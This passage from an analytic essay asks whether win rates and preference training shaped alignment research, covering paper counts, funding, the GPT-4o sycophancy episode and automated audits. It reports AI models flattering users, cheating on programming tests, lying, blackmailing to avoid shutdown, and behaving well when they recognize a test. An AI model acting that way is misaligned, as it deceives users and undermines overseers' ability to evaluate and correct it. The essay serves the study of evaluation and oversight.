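Two details limit how far the case applies to win rates. First, a thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing several, so the signal OpenAI singled out was not strictly a preference metric, although its tests did include comparisons. Second, people could see what was wrong within days. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". People may enjoy one flattering answer but get tired of the fiftieth.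 Longer tests can find that kind of fault, but not one that users never notice.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model over its behavior even when its metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to what testers noticed in conversation. In effect, it stopped treating users' approval as enough to justify a release.

That month, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model was in second place on Chatbot Arena, but the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta hadn't released. According to Lambert, Meta had tuned that version to please voters with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The released model later ranked far lower. The voters' preferences were real, but they were a poor guide to the model people could use.

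### What answer keys miss

Defenders of preference metrics can reply that answer keys are proxies too. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models' scores on a medical exam correlated only weakly with their clinical performance. A benchmark's average also gives every question the same weight, and there is no reason to think users would.

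Gutierrez and colleagues tried to learn better weights from preferences. They used more than 4,000 language models and about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. Each question receives a weight, and a model's score is the sum of the weights of the questions it answers correctly. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small over pairs of models:

loss = ln( 1 + e^−(score of preferred model − score of other model) )

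This is a form of the reward model's loss, applied to whole models instead of single answers. A question gets more weight if the models people prefer tend to answer it correctly.

The team learned the weights from small and medium-sized models, then tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. With equal weights, the benchmarks' ranking of these large models had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by helpfulness and 0.20 with their ranking by honesty. With the learned weights, both rank correlations rose to about 0.71. Models' answers to ordinary test questions therefore already contained much of what made them preferred, but averaging the benchmarks equally had hidden it.

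This weakens the argument from low correlations, since a flaw in the plain average may explain why it disagrees with preferences. But it can't show that the preferences were right, because the method takes them as the target. Reward models trained on earlier judgments had simulated the preferences, so they weren't people's own choices, and with a different reward model the correlation for helpfulness reached only 0.33. If a reward model overrates confident answers, the weights will favor whichever questions confident models get right.

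Lambert's more practical defense is that style is part of what people want from an answer. In the examples he collected, models trained only to imitate good answers tended to write a single block of prose. After preference training, they gave the same facts with the definition first, followed by headings and numbered lists, which made the answers easier to use. On this view, some of the style that judges rewarded in the study by Feuer and colleagues does make answers more helpful.

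He also argues that preference training needn't damage a model's other abilities. In Tülu 3, an open set of models and training methods that he worked on, the preference stage improved mathematics, coding and instruction following as well as conversation. Feuer and colleagues, by contrast, measured losses in world knowledge, so such losses probably depend on the data and on how carefully developers train. But the Tülu 3 developers knew about the improvements because they also ran tests with answer keys. For Olmo 3, a later open model, the team passed over the versions that LLM judges scored highest and chose one that did better at mathematics, code and reasoning.

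Finally, defenders can point out that people working on preference training discovered many of its failures. John Schulman helped write OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan and was one of the three researchers who measured overoptimization that year. Wen and colleagues used standard RLHF tools and Chatbot Arena's data, and OpenAI published the account of its own mistake. This is good evidence that the research community could correct itself, but weaker evidence for the win rate, because in most of these cases researchers needed a different measure to see the problem. Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had become misleading only because they had chosen tasks with known answers.

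## Did the measure change what alignment researchers worked on?

Critics say that win rates drew researchers away from problems such as hidden goals. Several people have counted papers, staff and grants by topic. Their counts can show whether the supposedly neglected topics shrank, but not what researchers would have worked on after 2022 without preference metrics.

### Papers by topic

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history of the field up to June 2026, uses keyword searches to count preprints.

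| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reward models and preference optimization | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| All safety papers | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

Preference work grew 71-fold in four years, while interpretability grew between nine- and tenfold, nearly as fast as safety research as a whole. Interpretability never shrank, but it grew more slowly than safety research between 2021 and 2024, when its paper count went from about 20% of the count for all safety papers to 12%. The figure rose to 17% in 2025, when interpretability also grew faster than preference work.

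A fall in a topic's share of researchers is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. If 20 of 100 researchers study interpretability and another 100 arrive who all study preferences, interpretability's share falls from 20% to 10% even though nobody has left it.

Keyword searches are also crude, since a paper may mention DPO without having much to do with alignment. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to group papers by meaning instead. It reports only that preference alignment had passed 200 papers a year by 2025, as had reasoning and long-context modeling. Both counts show that the topic grew quickly, but their figures for its size may differ by a factor of almost nine.

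A third count covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models classify the papers by title and abstract, mainly to show how little safety research deals with racial harm. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33% of safety papers, although the number of papers rose from about 19 to about 417. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, fell from 18% to 0.6%, while the number of papers barely changed, from about six to about eight.

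Over the six years, Silva counted 761 papers on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 398 on alignment training and 113 on scalable oversight (helping people supervise work they can't easily judge). Control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk had 28 papers in total.

That last figure understates the work on tests of dangerous behavior, because conference proceedings miss much of it. Silva's count leaves out workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test would naturally be published. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 64 papers on such tests from roughly one year: 34 on capabilities in general, 13 on autonomy, 11 on whether models understand their own situation, and 6 on weapons of mass destruction.

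### Newcomers and people who switched

Most of the thousands of preference papers probably came from people who had never worked on alignment. If so, the papers are weak evidence of what alignment researchers gave up.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Preference papers grew about 41-fold over the same period. Even if all 600 people had worked on nothing else in 2025, each would have had to lead about three preference papers that year to account for the total, so most of the papers probably came from outside this group. The estimate covers organizations known for safety work, and a commenter pointed out that it misses many academics, but it would have to be far too low to change this conclusion.

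Comparing two of the counts supports the same conclusion. From 2020 to 2025, the interpretability papers that Silva classed as safety research numbered about 62% of the interpretability preprints counted in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. For alignment training and preference preprints, the figure was about 13%. These percentages are rough because the two sources define their topics differently and didn't match individual papers. But the gap is wide, and the most likely explanation is that most people who wrote about preference optimization weren't presenting it as safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* similarly concludes that RLHF stopped being a safety topic because it had become the standard way to finish training a commercial model.

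Newcomers also came to write most papers in safety research under a narrower definition. In another count, which covered three leading machine learning conferences, 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 had identifiable ties to known safety organizations, AI companies or funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The established groups wrote many more papers than before, but the number from everyone else rose from 4 to about 800.

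These paper counts don't track individual researchers, so they can't show how many switched topics. This is a serious gap because the field was small when win rates became popular. If 30 of the 300 researchers in 2022 had put off work on deception to raise win rates, a tenth of the field would have changed topics.

The best evidence about established researchers comes from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers (39%), was about enhancing human feedback. Interpretability had 19 papers, robustness 10 and tests for dangerous capabilities 9. One paper was about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. None was about controlling models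 that might be misaligned.

Much of the work in this category tried to address the main weakness of preference metrics, even though the concentration resembles what critics feared. The category covers cases where "people might struggle to give adequate feedback", and it includes debate and the use of AI systems to help human judges. Delaney and colleagues also suggest a commercial reason for the companies' interest. RLHF began as a safety technique but made products more helpful and less likely to offend customers, so companies had reason to work on it whatever score they used.

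They didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to study model organisms, and thought progress might be slow without outside funding. But Anthropic went on to publish several such studies, including one in which a team hid a goal in a model and other teams tried to find it.

### Staff and money

New safety organizations mostly formed around topics that win rates don't measure. In McAleese's table, the three organizations that specialize in testing models for dangerous abilities or behavior were all founded in 2023 and have about 100 staff in total. Nine interpretability groups founded since 2022 have about 82. The table has no category for preference training, although some of the groups it lists under "LLM safety" may do it.

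Grants don't show a move toward preference work either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found no individual grants for reward modeling and about $97 million for evaluations, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. The evaluations total includes funding for entire government institutes, so it overstates spending on test design. Interpretability received about $1 million in identifiable grants, yet the number of papers on it multiplied. Companies paid for much of the research on reward modeling and interpretability from their own budgets, which grant records don't cover.

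The critics have their best case in scalable oversight. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to align systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Arb Research, in its yearly review for 2025, found "no named successor". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that less effort had gone into developing them than he had hoped.

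Win rates may have had little to do with this. Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to start working on a medium-sized version of GPT-3. His estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100. If the methods didn't work on the models people had, researchers had a good reason to work on something else for a few years.

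Most of the neglected topics grew, though some grew less than people wanted. The counts rule out the claim that preference metrics ended work on other alignment topics, but they don't show whether those topics would have grown faster without the metrics.

### Would RLHF have come anyway?

Christiano defended his years of work on RLHF partly by claiming that it had done little to speed up dangerous AI, and in early 2023 he argued about this with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

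Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano replied that people could now talk to the model directly, that it was easy to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited head-to-head comparisons in which an RLHF model did only modestly better than one trained without RLHF.

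Another commenter objected to those comparisons because they were themselves a kind of preference test. A chatbot's average performance on ordinary requests is a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of users try to make it say something appalling. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, which was hostile to users and which one outsider guessed hadn't been through RLHF. He thought this determined whether a company could sell the product. Someone else answered that Microsoft had probably just trained its model badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

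Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the 10 billion dollars than it had seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at 200 to 500 billion dollars for 2023, so his figure meant an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that an increase of this size might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building AGI and thought a race between large companies could make things much worse.

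They still disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano was sure that somebody would have used RLHF once it mattered commercially. He said John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if people had argued strongly enough that it would speed up commercialization. He added that the only other company with a comparable system, Anthropic, largely consisted of the same people.

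Neither Christiano nor Habryka thought that win rates had made RLHF popular. In Christiano's account, companies adopt whatever makes their models useful, and in Habryka's, safety researchers gave them a technique that did. In both accounts, RLHF became popular after it succeeded commercially.

The dates fit fairly well with the idea that ChatGPT, rather than the measure, drew researchers to preference training. OpenAI published InstructGPT's win rates in early 2022, but the number of preference preprints rose only from 25 to 43 that year. It jumped to 275 in 2023, after ChatGPT, and to 1,010 in 2024. The causes are hard to separate, though, because 2023 also brought DPO, which made preference training much simpler, and MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which made testing cheap. A student who could train a model on a few graphics processors and get a score the same day had good reason to choose this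 topic. Even if newcomers came because of ChatGPT, the score probably helped determine what they worked on.

Christiano warned against equating "RLHF progress" with "alignment progress" and listed the follow-up work he wanted, including preventing rare but serious failures, getting correct answers where people can't judge them, finding cases where a model knows something it isn't saying, and building small examples of the failures he feared most. Conference authors mostly worked on other things. Silva counted only 14 papers on scheming and deception and 3 on model organisms.

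### After the chat era

The leading companies moved on from chat preference tests quite quickly. Lambert divides recent evaluation into four overlapping periods. In the chat era of 2022 and 2023, developers tested basic knowledge and conversational style. From 2023 to 2024 they added mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety, and from 2024 to 2026 they focused on hard reasoning problems and tool use. They now test whether models can complete whole professional tasks.

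More than half of the preference preprints from 2021 to 2025 appeared in 2025, well after the chat era. If anyone focused on win rates for too long, it was probably academics more than the companies that had started using them.

Lambert thinks popular benchmarks reflect the training goals of their time. On that view, developers first wanted good chatbots and then chose tests to match, so critics who blame the tests have cause and effect backwards. But he also describes evaluations inside the companies as "more of a training target than a monitoring lens", and says developers work to raise their scores on 50 or more of them. So a test chosen to match developers' goals can later determine what they do next.

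According to Lambert, companies still run preference tests, in which people compare outputs side by side, for qualities that benchmarks can't measure. But at least one of RLHF's main advocates now relies on something else for alignment.

### How an automated audit works

Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He called automated auditing "the best alignment metric we have to date", though a very imperfect one. An audit involves three models:

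1. An auditing agent receives a scenario to investigate. The target model might be working as a shopping assistant for the dark web, for example, or might face a shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people.
2. The agent tries to get the target to misbehave.
3. A separate judge model reads the record of what happened and scores the target's behavior.

The judge is a language model, as in AlpacaEval, but it rates how badly one model behaved under pressure instead of choosing the better of two answers. The agent also actively tries to elicit bad behavior, whereas the prompts in a preference test are mostly ordinary requests that seldom tempt a model to do anything terrible.

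Early in 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. By his account, audit results then improved over about six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, did much better than the two Claude 4 models released in May. Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. He thought other tests and users' impressions showed the same trend.

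Ren and colleagues had found that preference scores largely follow a model's general ability. But tests of misbehavior evidently don't just measure ability, because some of the models that worried Leike in early 2025 were more capable than their predecessors and seemed to behave worse.

Models may behave well because they realize they are being tested. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 before release, using a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The model recognized that it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use.

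Suppose a model recognizes 26% of tests, always behaves well in those, and is equally tempted to misbehave in all tests. The measured rate of misbehavior would then be 74% of the true rate, an error too small to make a bad model look good. But the benchmarks weren't necessarily audits, and the error could be much larger if the most extreme scenarios are both the most tempting and the easiest to recognize.

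Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The final model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. This is encouraging, because if awareness had been hiding bad behavior, we would have expected measured misbehavior to rise when awareness fell.

Auditing isn't the only replacement. *Alignment is not solved* lists "PGR", or performance gap recovered, as a measure for scalable oversight and for training strong models with weaker supervisors:

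PGR = (score with weak supervision − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

If a weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the strong model has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the lowest and highest scores, for a PGR of 50%. Unlike a win rate, PGR can only be calculated for tasks with known correct answers. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, even though its scalable oversight work concentrated on such tasks for much of 2025.

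### Training against what developers can see

One possible reading is that alignment researchers outgrew preference comparisons. Comparisons helped developers build models that followed instructions. Developers then needed to know whether those models would blackmail or deceive people, so they built tests for that. Christiano had hoped for something close to this when he argued for building the basic version first, and Marks wanted something similar in his argument with Ngo.

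Developers may have exchanged one target for another. Leike says audits have been useful in guiding Anthropic's work on misalignment, so they aren't just a check on the finished product. His colleagues made example answers, training prompts and artificial data for the reward model to stop models from blackmailing people, or doing similar things, to avoid being shut down. The measured rate of this behavior fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. That could mean the models learned not to harm people for their own ends, or only that they learned to recognize this family of scenarios, which would be a smaller achievement.

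The judge could also share the target's blind spots. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* worried that in automated research, closely related models would make the same mistakes, with nothing independent to correct them. The same could happen in an audit if the agent, the target and the judge all come from one company.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI gave a similarly hopeful account in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thought models were becoming more aligned by several measures as they became more capable, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. He also thought developers had arguably passed the point where human supervision could keep models safe, and that alignment had kept improving instead of stalling as "RLHF runs out of steam". He credited this partly to the absence of serious scheming by models, which lets developers use them to monitor other models.

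One commenter replied that developers will keep training against whatever misbehavior they can observe, so that over time "your model looks aligned no matter what". The commenter also said that OpenAI argued in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, that the models couldn't yet work alone for long enough to be a danger, rather than relying on monitoring to rule out serious misalignment.

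This applies John Wentworth's old complaint about RLHF to audits. The complaint is strongest where developers train on scenarios very similar to the ones they test. In the extreme case, a model would pass the audit whether or not it was aligned, so the result would be no evidence either way. Barak accepted that monitoring and testing miss things, but thought the gap between observed and actual alignment had limits. He asked a critic whether today's models had large amounts of undetected misalignment, and added that everyday experience of the models had improved too. The critic answered that there was "no way to reliably tell", and that everyday experience could miss the same things as the tests.

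Researchers can partly check the audits by planting flaws in models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in *AuditBench*. They can also keep some scenarios out of training and see whether a model that does well on the familiar ones does equally well on the others.
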